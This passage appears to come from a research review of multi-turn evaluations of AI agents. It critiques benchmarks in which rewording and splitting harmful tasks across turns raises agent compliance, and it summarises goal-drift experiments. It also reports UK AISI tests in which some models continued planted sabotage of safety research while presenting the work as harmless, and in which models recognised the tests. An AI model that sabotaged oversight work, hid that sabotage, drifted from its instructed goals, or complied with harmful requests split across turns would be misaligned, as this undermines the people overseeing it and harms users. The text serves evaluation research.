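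A good starting point is to test three versions of each task. In the first, the user gives all the content in one message. In the second, the user gives the same content piece by piece over several turns. The third adds harmless filler exchanges, unrelated to the task, to make the conversation longer. If filler alone raises the failure rate, the cause is length or distraction. If only the piecemeal version raises it, the cause is how the content arrives or what the model did in earlier turns.

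### The same instructions, whole and in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) made the first two of these comparisons for ordinary tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. They split 600 instructions into short pieces and tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. In the *full* condition, the model received the original instruction. In the *concatenated* condition, it received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. In the *gradual* condition, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn.

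One of the problems concerns a boy who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The gradual version starts by asking only how long he will take to get ready, and the melting may not be mentioned until the last turn. A model that answers before then will give three hours and later have to correct it to five.

The concatenated condition, which presents all the pieces together as a list, checks whether the rewriting lost information or made the instructions harder to understand. The models' scores fell by 39% in the gradual condition, but on the list they retained 95.1% of their full-instruction score on average, so rewording explains little of the loss. Small models were more sensitive to the rewording, and three of them lost 8% to 14% on the list alone. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025)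 therefore uses the concatenated score as its reference, and reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep about 60% of it when instructions arrive gradually.

The 39% is probably an underestimate. A gradual conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so the model may get several attempts, whereas it gets only one in the other two conditions.

Two further conditions help explain the loss. In one, the user restates every piece in a final message after the gradual conversation. In the other, the user repeats everything revealed so far at each turn. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

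| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Gradual | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Gradual, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Gradual, with everything repeated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

For GPT-4o, the gap between the concatenated and gradual conditions is 32 points. Restating the task at the end recovers about 18 of them. The other 14 must come from the earlier conversation, because the last message contains everything the model needs. Laban and Hayashi found that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier answers. But they did not test neutral filler, so we can't tell how much of the 14 points comes from those early answers and how much from the longer context.

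In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further division made little difference, so the loss also does not build up turn by turn. An evaluator who compared only one turn with eight might have concluded that the problem grows with length.

### Lower ability or lower reliability

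Laban and Hayashi also divided the loss into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs, and its *unreliability* is the difference between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Between the full and gradual conditions, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could usually still do the tasks, but much less dependably.

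This division is less informative for pass-or-fail tasks, which make up four of the six. If a model's chance of solving each problem fell from 90% to 60%, it would still solve nearly all of them at least twice in ten runs. Its aptitude would stay close to 100, and the whole decline would appear as unreliability. The rise in unreliability is therefore compatible with a lower chance of success on every problem.

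Another experiment gives better evidence that early turns affect later ones. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions dropped from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in gradual conversations it stayed at around 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at temperature zero in practice, and in a conversation a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the exchange.

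The newest of these 15 models date from spring 2025. *Found in Conversation* (2026) repeated the concatenated and gradual conditions on five models, and trained them to wait for missing information and then answer as they would in a single turn. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in gradual conversations rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The correct answers used in training came from the model's own single-turn behaviour, so the model already had much of the ability it failed to use in conversation.

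### Rewording and splitting at the same time

Safety benchmarks rarely separate the effect of wording from the effect of multiple turns so carefully. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful tasks for agents that use files, databases, browsers and command lines. Each task has a single-turn version and a version that a language model rewrote as two to seven turns. Across six models, the share of harmful tasks completed was on average 16 percentage points higher in the multi-turn version. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

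Part of this range reflects how much room each model had to get worse. DeepSeek-v3.2 already completed about 80% of the single-turn tasks, compared with 45% for Claude. As a share of the tasks each model had not completed, the net increases were almost the same, at 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 49% for Claude. The figure for GPT-5.2 is about 22%, so that model appears less sensitive to the change.

Refusals also fell, by 6.0 to 28.1 points, even though the agent has more chances to refuse in the longer version, where a refusal at any turn counts. The increase therefore does not simply reflect easier work, though splitting a task might help an agent carry it out.

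However, the rewriting makes each request look less harmful and also spreads the task over several turns, and either change could reduce refusals. The comparison has no concatenated condition, which would separate the two effects by putting all the rewritten turns into one message. If agents completed as many harmful tasks from that message as they did over several turns, the wording would explain nearly all of the difference.

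The way a task is rewritten appears to matter a lot. When four experts rewrote 100 tasks by hand, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's completion rate rose 54 points, from 39% to 93%. On another subset of 100 tasks, rewritten automatically, the rate rose 45 points, compared with 27 on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues ran that subset three times, and the standard deviation between runs was below three points. The choice of tasks therefore affects the result much more than randomness between runs.

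On 70 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Li and colleagues lengthened conversations either by dividing the harmful task more finely or by inserting simple, unrelated tasks as filler between its turns. Harmful completions increased with length in both cases, and finer division had the larger effect. The filler result suggests that extra turns can matter even when their content is irrelevant. But the filler separated the parts of a task that was already rewritten and split, so the increase could come from the greater distance between those parts. Placing the same filler before the original single-turn request would show whether length alone makes this model more compliant.

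Like *Unsafer in Many Turns*, *SafeMT* (2025) compared different formats. It tested chat models that accept images as well as text, using single prompts and dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. Harmful replies became more common as the dialogues got longer. For Gemma 3, the increase from one prompt to two turns was especially large. As with the two-piece instructions, a jump that early is more likely to come from the change of format than from gradual accumulation.

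### Where the risky request appears

The benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues tests whether agents accept a dangerous change more readily after a series of harmless ones. It contains 157 scripted conversations, or *chains*, including 22 harmless controls. In one chain, the user asks the agent to read a company's deployment policy, explain it and update a threshold. Later the user asks for a change that would let the company release software without human approval.

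Nine models produced 1,403 scored outcomes, and 44.4% of them were unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest rate, at 92.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 20.5%. The scoring is conservative because the 19.8% of outcomes that the judge could not classify do not count as unsafe.

The unsafe rate was lower when the risky request came in the first turn than when it came later, and highest when it came in turns 3 to 10. Bisconti and colleagues take this as support for their idea that gradual normalisation makes agents less careful. But requests in different positions belong to different chains, so they also differ in content. The main results don't include a test of the same risky request with and without its preceding turns.

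The unsafe rate in this benchmark depends heavily on the content of the request. GPT-5.3 Codex ended in an unsafe state in 23.1% of outcomes overall, but in 100% of outcomes where the request would weaken human control over AI systems. If such requests are more common in the middle of conversations, the unsafe rate would be higher there even if the earlier turns had no effect. The most dangerous arrangement of requests also differs between models. Devstral 2512 failed on every chain with an early risky request and did better when the conversation changed direction suddenly. GPT-5.3 Codex did well on early requests but failed on 72% of the chains that escalated most slowly.

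To test the effect of position, an evaluator could present each risky request at turn 1, turn 5 and turn 10. At the later positions, half of the runs would keep the original earlier turns and half would have neutral filler instead. The files should be identical in every run when the request arrives. Otherwise, an agent at turn 10 might be working on documents it had already edited. A clean-history control should restore the environment along with the text for the same reason.

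If each of 135 risky chains were run once in each of two conditions, the standard error of the difference between conditions for one model would be about six percentage points. It would be smaller if both versions of a chain tended to end the same way. Bisconti and colleagues ran each chain only once per model and list this as a limitation. Repeated runs would also show whether a model fails some chains every time or has a moderate chance of failing each one.

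### When the opportunity comes late

If the user makes a risky request at turn 8 and the agent complies 40% of the time regardless of what came before, its failure rate is zero for the first seven turns and 40% at turn 8. The rate rises because the agent can't comply with a request before the user makes it, not because the agent has become more dangerous during the conversation.

The number of turns is also a poor measure of the number of opportunities for unsafe behavior. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares MT-AgentRisk, in which every turn advances the harmful task, with ASEval, in which conversations average 6.7 user messages and tool results, of which only 1.8 contain a harmful instruction. Adding ten turns to a conversation like those in MT-AgentRisk therefore adds far more opportunities than adding ten to one like those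 in ASEval.

Late opportunities make the main result of *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) hard to interpret. The benchmark has 35 scenarios in settings such as finance, software operations and customer service. A language model plays the user and responds to what the agent does, and conversations last 14.7 turns on average. GPT-4o did something unsafe in 5% of conversations limited to one turn, 11% of those limited to four, 17% of those limited to eight and 22% of full-length ones. All 13 models showed the same upward trend, and Asif and colleagues conclude from this that short tests underestimate risk.

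That conclusion is correct as a statement about total risk, but the trend is not evidence of accumulation. The shorter tests allow fewer turns without moving the risky request earlier, so a conversation that ends after one turn will often end before the agent has had anything dangerous to do. In the one full user script that the paper prints, the risky request comes only in a later phase, and Asif and colleagues label only three of their 22 types of attack as one-shot.

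A cumulative failure rate also rises whenever later turns carry any risk. The hazard, which is the risk per turn among conversations that have not yet failed, is more informative. The table gives the average hazard, calculated from the published rates assuming that the shorter tests resemble the full conversations cut short and that full conversations last 14.7 turns.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turns 2 to 4 | Turns 5 to 8 | Turn 9 to the end |
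|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

The hazard falls in all three cases. As with METR's tasks, differences between scenarios alone could explain the fall. The fall also does not rule out accumulation, because later turns may contain fewer opportunities. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to record when each opportunity occurred and calculate the risk per opportunity.

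In the paper's rates for different turn limits, about 53% of all eventual failures, averaged across the 13 models, happened within four turns. Failures seem to come later in a separate result from the same paper. Among 16 unsafe conversations, none failed in the first four turns and half had failed by turn 11. Those 16 conversations are too few to outweigh the rates, and they cannot be typical of the whole set.

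Survival analysis can handle conversations where the first risky request comes late and conversations that end without failure. *Helpful to a Fault* uses it to study how many turns pass before an agent first helps with an illegal task. Agents completed substantially more of these tasks in its multi-turn test than with single-turn prompting. Such an analysis would test accumulation better if it counted turns from the first risky request instead of from the start of the conversation.

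Agents also differ in how often they act when they have the opportunity. In Bisconti and colleagues' benchmark, running GPT-5.3 Codex in a different harness reduced its unsafe rate from 23.1% to 3.8%. But the agent rarely edited files in that harness, even when the request was harmless, so the lower rate mostly reflects its inactivity.

### Giving both conditions the same number of attempts

A user can ask again after a refusal. A conversation with five risky requests gives the agent five chances to fail, while a single-turn test with one request gives it one. If the agent has a 10% chance of complying with each request, independently of the others, it will comply at least once in five requests with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The fair comparison is between one conversation with five requests and five fresh conversations with one request each, counting either set as a failure if the agent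 complies with any of its five requests.

If the single conversation fails more often than the fresh attempts, something in its history makes the agent more compliant. If it fails less often, an earlier refusal may make later refusals more likely. Without the fresh attempts, an evaluator might conclude that the agent's resistance had weakened when it had only had more chances to fail.

Evaluators need to run these fresh attempts because the formula is accurate only if all scenarios are equally risky. Asif and colleagues repeated full conversations with GPT-4o and found that 23% of scenario-attack combinations failed in a single run, while 51% failed at least once in ten. If every combination had had a 23% chance of failing in each run, 93% would have failed at least once. Testing more often therefore reveals more failures even when the conversations are no longer, but the paper has no matching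 set of repeated single-turn attempts.

The same study measures what happens after an agent first refuses. GPT-4o went on to do something unsafe in 27% of the conversations where it had initially refused, and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. Repetition could explain some of this, since each renewed request is another chance for the agent to act unsafely. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the table on refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses and later acts unsafely in 4% of risky conversations, but its total unsafe rate in the main results is 2%.

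*BLINDSPOT* also makes a stronger comparison, using a second simulated user that cannot see the agent's replies. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 11% with this user and 22% with the responsive one. The other models' rates were 1.6 to 4.0 times as high with the responsive user. Asif and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling does not fully explain the risk of long conversations. That is reasonable, but the responsive user also makes different requests. It might be finding requests that the agent is more likely to accept, while the agent's tendency to comply with any given request stays the same. Giving the final request to a fresh copy of the agent, along with any facts it needs, would help show whether the earlier conversation changed that tendency.

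Budgets also matter for comparisons between test methods. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of automated methods for eliciting harmful answers over several turns changed substantially when all the methods had the same number of turns and retries and the same judge.

The direction of the bias depends on the scoring rule. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, extra turns gave models more chances to succeed, so the measured loss was too small. In MT-AgentRisk, extra turns give the agent more chances to refuse. In *BLINDSPOT*, extra turns give the agent more chances to act unsafely, so long conversations look worse even when the risk from each request stays constant.

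### Risks that no single request contains

Benchmark designers have a good reason to test whole sequences, even without these controls. Some actions are unsafe only because of what happened earlier. Asif and colleagues give the example of a manager's approval that was valid early in a conversation but has expired by the time the agent shares a confidential file. The request may look the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to know whether the approval is still valid to tell whether the agent should comply. The invoice split into four payments is another example.

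In Bisconti and colleagues' scenarios about loss of human control, the risk may come from a small edit or a contradiction between two documents, and the agent has to notice what the edit would do. They argue that companies trying to comply with the EU's AI Act should therefore test whole sequences of actions as well as single prompts. That argument would hold even if agents had the same tendencies at every turn, because people use agents for long sequences of work.

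An agent's own actions can also create risk by moving it into a state where further risky actions are more likely. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* describes this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action changes the environment's state and the new state affects the next action. A test that always starts from a safe state will miss this effect, even if it measures the agent's behaviour in that state perfectly.

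For these risks, removing the earlier turns is not a fair control, because it also removes the reason the final action is wrong. The concatenated condition avoids this problem. In the expired-approval example, one group of agents could read in a single message that a manager approved the transfer, that the approval has since expired, and that the user wants the file sent now. A second group could learn the same facts over ten turns, and a third could receive the single message after nine turns of neutral filler. All three groups should have the same files and permissions.

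If all three groups share the file equally often, the agents treat expired approvals as valid, and a one-message test is enough to reveal this. If only the second group shares it more often, the agents can apply the rule but fail to do so when the facts are spread across a conversation. A higher rate in the third group would suggest that the length of the context is the cause.

*BLINDSPOT* includes *safe twins*, which keep the course of a conversation as similar as possible but replace the forbidden request with a permitted one. This reveals agents that achieve safety by refusing too much. Claude Opus 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 4% but completed only 74% of the safe twins, while Llama-3.3-70B had an unsafe rate of 7% and completed 98%. To measure what the conversation history contributes, an evaluator would instead have to keep the request and the relevant facts constant and change the conversation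 that leads up to them.

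## Goal drift and the continuation of earlier misconduct

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its original instructions over the course of a run. It can happen even when the agent carries out each action competently. The definition doesn't specify whether the cause is a fixed disposition that has more chances to appear in a longer run or history dependence.

### A fund manager with two goals

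*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift by putting a model in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each quarter the model receives news, a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can look up each company's carbon emissions, buy and sell stocks, and move on to the next quarter. Its instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. It cannot do both, because the fast-growing stocks all have high emissions.

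In one setting, the agent works for 30 quarters under pressure to abandon its goal. Clients complain about poor returns, for example, and news articles praise competitors with other priorities, but no message contains an instruction to change the goal. In another, the instructions require the agent to maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers chose in advance how many quarters the fund would take to reach that figure, from 2 to 64, and scored the ten quarters that followed. A third setting combines the change of goal with pressure.

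There are two drift scores, and each compares a test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no switch. Let *φ* be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal. Drift through action is then

max(0, *φ* in the baseline run − *φ* in the test run).

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only after a switch. It measures how much more of the final portfolio, compared with the baseline, is still in stocks the agent should have sold. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so random variation alone produces some apparent drift. If the difference varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be 0.04.

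The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under pressure, with instructions that simply stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions completely.

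Some of the behavior scored as drift was probably present from the first quarter. The baseline runs all used the more forceful instructions, so the scores for the simpler instructions include the effects of both the wording and the pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. To reach that score over 30 quarters, an agent must put less than a tenth of its total budget into the right stocks. Unless later sales greatly enlarged the budget, these two agents must have abandoned their goal within the first few quarters. That looks more like a disposition to give in to the pressure than a slow decline.

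The simulation also builds in some history dependence. Once an agent had acted against its goal, it began to receive articles praising the fund's new direction. A first lapse therefore increased the later pressure on the agent, apart from any effect of its own earlier text.

The switching results are better evidence that history matters, because drift grew with the number of quarters spent on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of profit-seeking. It drifted only slightly through inaction, in the hardest condition. All the models had higher drift scores for inaction than for action. Agents tended to buy the right new stocks but keep the wrong old ones.

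### Distance or imitation

A longer first phase puts more text between the instructions and the scored quarters, and it also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these two possible explanations for goal drift by replacing the first phase with artificial text.

To test the effect of distance, they replaced the whole first phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. They kept the pressure in the scored quarters so that the agent still faced a conflict. Drift hardly grew with length and, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, was much lower than after a real first phase.

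The test for imitation kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies with random strings, so the context showed an agent that answered every message with gibberish. Drift rose with the number of these examples.

The results favour imitation over distance, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence for imitation only suggestive. They compared drift in the gibberish test with drift in the original runs across five phase lengths, and found six correlations, ranging from 0.16 to 0.89, for the three models that drifted. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only one did. Even high correlations would be weak evidence here, because any two scores that both rise with length are correlated.

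The first test also does not rule out an effect of distance when the intervening text is meaningful, because a repeated token is easy to ignore. In the second test, an agent that copied the gibberish would call no tools and buy nothing, which earns the maximum drift score even though the agent would have stopped working without adopting a different goal. The second test therefore shows that agents copy what they seem to have been doing, but not whether they also adopt the purpose behind it.

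In a further control, Arike and colleagues separated the effect of the agent's text from that of its environment by emptying the context at the end of the first phase but leaving the instructions and the portfolio in place. Drift no longer grew significantly with the length of that phase. The growth in the original runs must therefore come mainly from the text, not from having a larger and more complicated set of stocks to sell.

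Imitation can also keep an agent following its goal. Under pressure alone, an agent that follows its goal in the first few quarters fills its context with examples of doing so, and can continue by repeating them. After a switch, it has to depart from its earlier actions. This may be why forceful instructions nearly eliminated drift under pressure alone but not after a switch.

These results come from one environment, and each agent's switching runs all continued from a single recorded first phase. Twenty runs from one history give a good estimate of how the agent behaves after that history, but they can't show how much a different history would have changed the result.

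### Taking over a drifting run

If agents imitate the behaviour in their context, a reliable agent might start to drift after taking over from an unreliable one. Arike and colleagues tested this on a small scale by swapping histories between their most and least reliable models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they had.

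In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models. Under pressure alone, with profit as the goal, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The researchers then had each newer model spend ten quarters continuing a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally took actions that made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini held to the goal consistently.

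Menon and colleagues also had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had been through a goal switch, and ran a takeover test in a simulated emergency room, where the agent must place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while staff messages and patient deaths push it to rank them by medical need. In a separate test, each model continued its own 15-quarter history of pursuing profit after the researchers rewrote the original instructions to call for low emissions. The table shows which models consistently followed the instructed goal.

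| Model | Trading, takeover under pressure | Trading, takeover after 16-quarter first phase | Trading, takeover after 32-quarter first phase | Emergency room, takeover under pressure | Trading, own history with new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
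| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | no | no | no | no |

The newer models' good results under pressure alone therefore did not guarantee that they would resist a bad history. The inherited drift was much weaker in the emergency room, so the same model can inherit more drift in one setting than in another. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and because the models may have preferences about whom to treat first.

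Another possible reason is that mistakes last longer in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues score drift in each quarter as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

The drift score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. Existing holdings count as well as new purchases. If an agent inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks and spends $5 million a quarter on the right ones, but never sells the old stocks, then after ten quarters, ignoring growth, it has $50 million in the right stocks and $100 million in the wrong ones. Its drift score is 0.67 even though it never made a wrong purchase. Menon and colleagues saw this pattern after the 32-quarter first phase, where most models named the right goal and bought accordingly but kept the old holdings. In the emergency room task, by contrast, an agent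 can correct the whole queue by sorting it again.

Some of the drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed the goal perfectly only when the instructions specified that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. An evaluator could separate the effect of the inherited text from that of the inherited portfolio by giving each model the portfolio with an empty history, as Arike and colleagues did with the older models.

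Menon and colleagues expected that respect for instructions might explain which models resisted a bad history. To test this, they placed a user message asking for the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their good results elsewhere. But Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was the worst at resisting a bad history, and both Gemini models usually followed the user. How a model ranks two explicit instructions is therefore a poor predictor of how it will treat examples of past behaviour.

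### Continuing sabotage that another model began

The same method can test for more serious misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models do safety research as agents inside a simulated AI company. Some of this research would threaten the tested model's continued operation. *Sabotage* here means secretly undermining the research, for instance by weakening safeguards or introducing faults into oversight tools.

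UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models in 297 scenarios. In the *unprompted* test, the model does the whole task itself, with nothing in its history to suggest sabotage. Automated graders flagged a few runs, but human reviewers traced these to grading errors and found no sabotage by any model.

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also found no sabotage in an earlier round, which covered GPT-5 and three earlier Claude models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the research, so they had fewer opportunities to sabotage it. The later result for Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview is more informative because those models almost never refused.

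In the *continuation* test, a separate model writes a history in which the agent has already begun to sabotage the research. AISI cuts this history off at various points and presents it to the tested model as the model's own past work. The graders then record whether the model reports and corrects the problem or actively continues the sabotage.

AISI later repeated the test with methods designed to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives the June results, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the July results. No model sabotaged research in the unprompted test in either round. The table shows how often each model actively continued sabotage.

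| Model | First continuation test | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 14% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 0.1% |

The history changed Mythos 5's behavior, from no observed sabotage to continuing it in about one case in seven. The model's size or general ability does not explain this rate, since Opus 5, released a few weeks later, performs about as well on many tasks but continued in only 2 of 1,482 cases. Anthropic found a similar difference in its own audits, in which another model wrote harmful turns as if the tested model had written them. Mythos 5 was more susceptible to these turns than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8, but about as susceptible as Sonnet 4.6.

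The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 7% to 2% between the first test and June. AISI had changed its methods and replaced a pre-release version of the model with the released one, so either change could be responsible. A difference of a few percentage points between models from different rounds therefore means little. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, before releasing it, so there may be no comparable pre-release figure for that model.

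The models also differed in how openly they continued. In the first test, AISI looked at cases where the planted history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In June, the rate was 69% for Mythos 5, 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. The last two figures must come from very few cases, because those models rarely continued.

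The headline rates count only active continuation. A model could do the rest of its work honestly but leave the earlier sabotage in place without mentioning it, much as the fund manager buys the right stocks but keeps the wrong ones. The rates would presumably exclude such a model, although the damage would remain.

### Combining the chance of starting with the chance of continuing

A 7% continuation rate does not mean that a model sabotages 7% of its tasks. It estimates what happens once sabotage is already under way, which may be very rare. An agent can get into that position by starting the sabotage itself or by taking over work that someone else has sabotaged. If a run involves at most one of these, the probability of continued sabotage in a run is

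*s* × *c* + *h* × *d*.

Here *s* is the chance that the agent starts sabotaging, and *c* is the chance that it continues after starting. The chance that it inherits a sabotaged history is *h*, and the chance that it continues the sabotage from there is *d*. The unprompted test provides evidence about *s*, and the continuation test measures *d* for one kind of history. Neither test measures *c* directly, and *h* depends on how a company uses its agents.

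Suppose one in 10,000 of the histories that agents take over contains sabotage. At the July continuation rates, Mythos 5 would continue it in about 1.4 of every 100,000 takeovers, and Opus 5 in about 1.4 of every 10 million. If no agent ever inherited or began sabotage, both figures would be zero at any continuation rate. An agent that starts sabotage and then stops may already have done serious harm, so a low continuation rate does not make a high starting rate acceptable.

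AISI found no sabotage in the unprompted test, but *s* could still be above zero. If AISI ran each of the 297 scenarios once, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate for scenarios like these is about 1%. Multiplying that limit by a 7% chance of continuing gives 0.07%, or 7 runs in 10,000.

That multiplication assumes that a model continues its own sabotage as often as it continues planted sabotage, which could be badly wrong if the chance of sabotage differs between situations. Suppose that a model has no history dependence, with a 50% chance of sabotage at every opportunity in 1% of situations and no chance in the others. Its starting rate is 0.5%, and its continuation rate after planted histories spread evenly over all situations is also 0.5%. Multiplying these gives 0.0025%. But the model would start only in situations where it also has a 50% chance of continuing, so the true probability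 that it starts and continues is 0.25%, a hundred times as high.

AISI also considers a more direct link, in which models that readily continue sabotage are more likely to start it in situations the tests do not cover. It regards this link as possible but unproven. The data so far are of little use for testing it, because every model has an observed starting rate of zero.

Continuation matters more when many agents share their work. If each agent continued sabotage 13.6% of the time, independently of the others, the sabotage would persist through three successive handovers in only about 0.3% of cases. But if eight agents received the same sabotaged history at once, slightly more than one of them would continue the sabotage on average. AISI warns that planted histories could let one misaligned copy of a model spread its behaviour to others in this way.

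### Histories that the model did not write

A history written by another model is a fair test of how a model continues work it inherits, provided that the history resembles those that agents really inherit. It is less clearly a fair test of whether a model would persist in its own misconduct. AISI had little choice but to use such histories, since models that never sabotage research unprompted produce no natural histories of sabotage to continue. AISI suggests several ways such a model might still begin sabotage, such as misjudging what a user wants or escalating from a small violation to a larger one.

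The planted history could bias the result in either direction. It may contain statements of intent that the tested model would never have written, which could push the model further into misconduct than its own first lapse would. The earlier behaviour may also differ so much from the model's own that the model stops and reports it.

Comparing a model's own histories with other models' histories does not settle the matter by itself. When Anthropic replayed real incidents in which Claude models had acted destructively, a model was more likely to do so again when it continued its own history than another model's. Anthropic attributes this to selection, because the researchers had chosen histories in which the model went wrong, and these came from situations in which that model was unusually likely to do so. Menon and colleagues also expected a model's own history to have a stronger effect, but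 because earlier research suggests that models may recognise and favour their own writing. In their test with rewritten instructions, however, five of the seven newer models abandoned the goal they had been pursuing. The history in that test also contained no drift, because the model had followed the instructions it had at the time.

Little is known about whether models notice that someone else wrote the history. AISI has published figures on a related question, how often models say they might be in a test. Mythos 5 did so in 1.3% of continuation runs and never in the unprompted test. Opus 5 did so in 2.8% of continuation runs and 9.8% of unprompted runs, so planted histories did not make it voice suspicion more often. A model could still notice a foreign style without mentioning it or without concluding that it was being tested.

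The models can usually recognise the tests when asked. In July, when given one record from real use and one from AISI's simulation of the same kind of work, Opus 5 correctly identified which was which 95% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the earlier round, models judged single records and were close to chance. The models could also tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, partly because the scenarios involve higher stakes. AISI therefore cannot rule out that a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Recognition might also make a model behave worse, if it treats the sabotage as fiction and plays along.

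An evaluator could test whether authorship affects behaviour by instructing the model to write a sabotaged history, removing that instruction and having a fresh copy continue from it. Other copies would continue from a history in which another model takes the same actions, with the research files in the same state. A third group would continue from harmless work by that other model, to check whether an unfamiliar history alone changes behaviour. The evaluator could then ask some copies who wrote the earlier steps, to find out whether they can tell and whether those that can are less likely to continue the sabotage.

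## Whether long runs fail consistently or erratically

When an agent attempts the same task many times, a settled wrong belief or goal should make it fail in much the same way each time, whereas an agent that fails by chance should go wrong differently from run to run, or succeed on the next attempt. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that smarter systems tend to fail erratically, as a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour that serves no single goal.

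### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same four-option question many times. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The squared distance between a given answer and the correct one is then 0 if the answer is right and 2 if it is wrong. The average over many attempts splits exactly into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

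Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average.

Two hypothetical models each get 40% of their answers wrong on ten questions. The first is always right on six questions and, on each of the other four, picks the same wrong option every time. The second has a 60% chance of being right on each question and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

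| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
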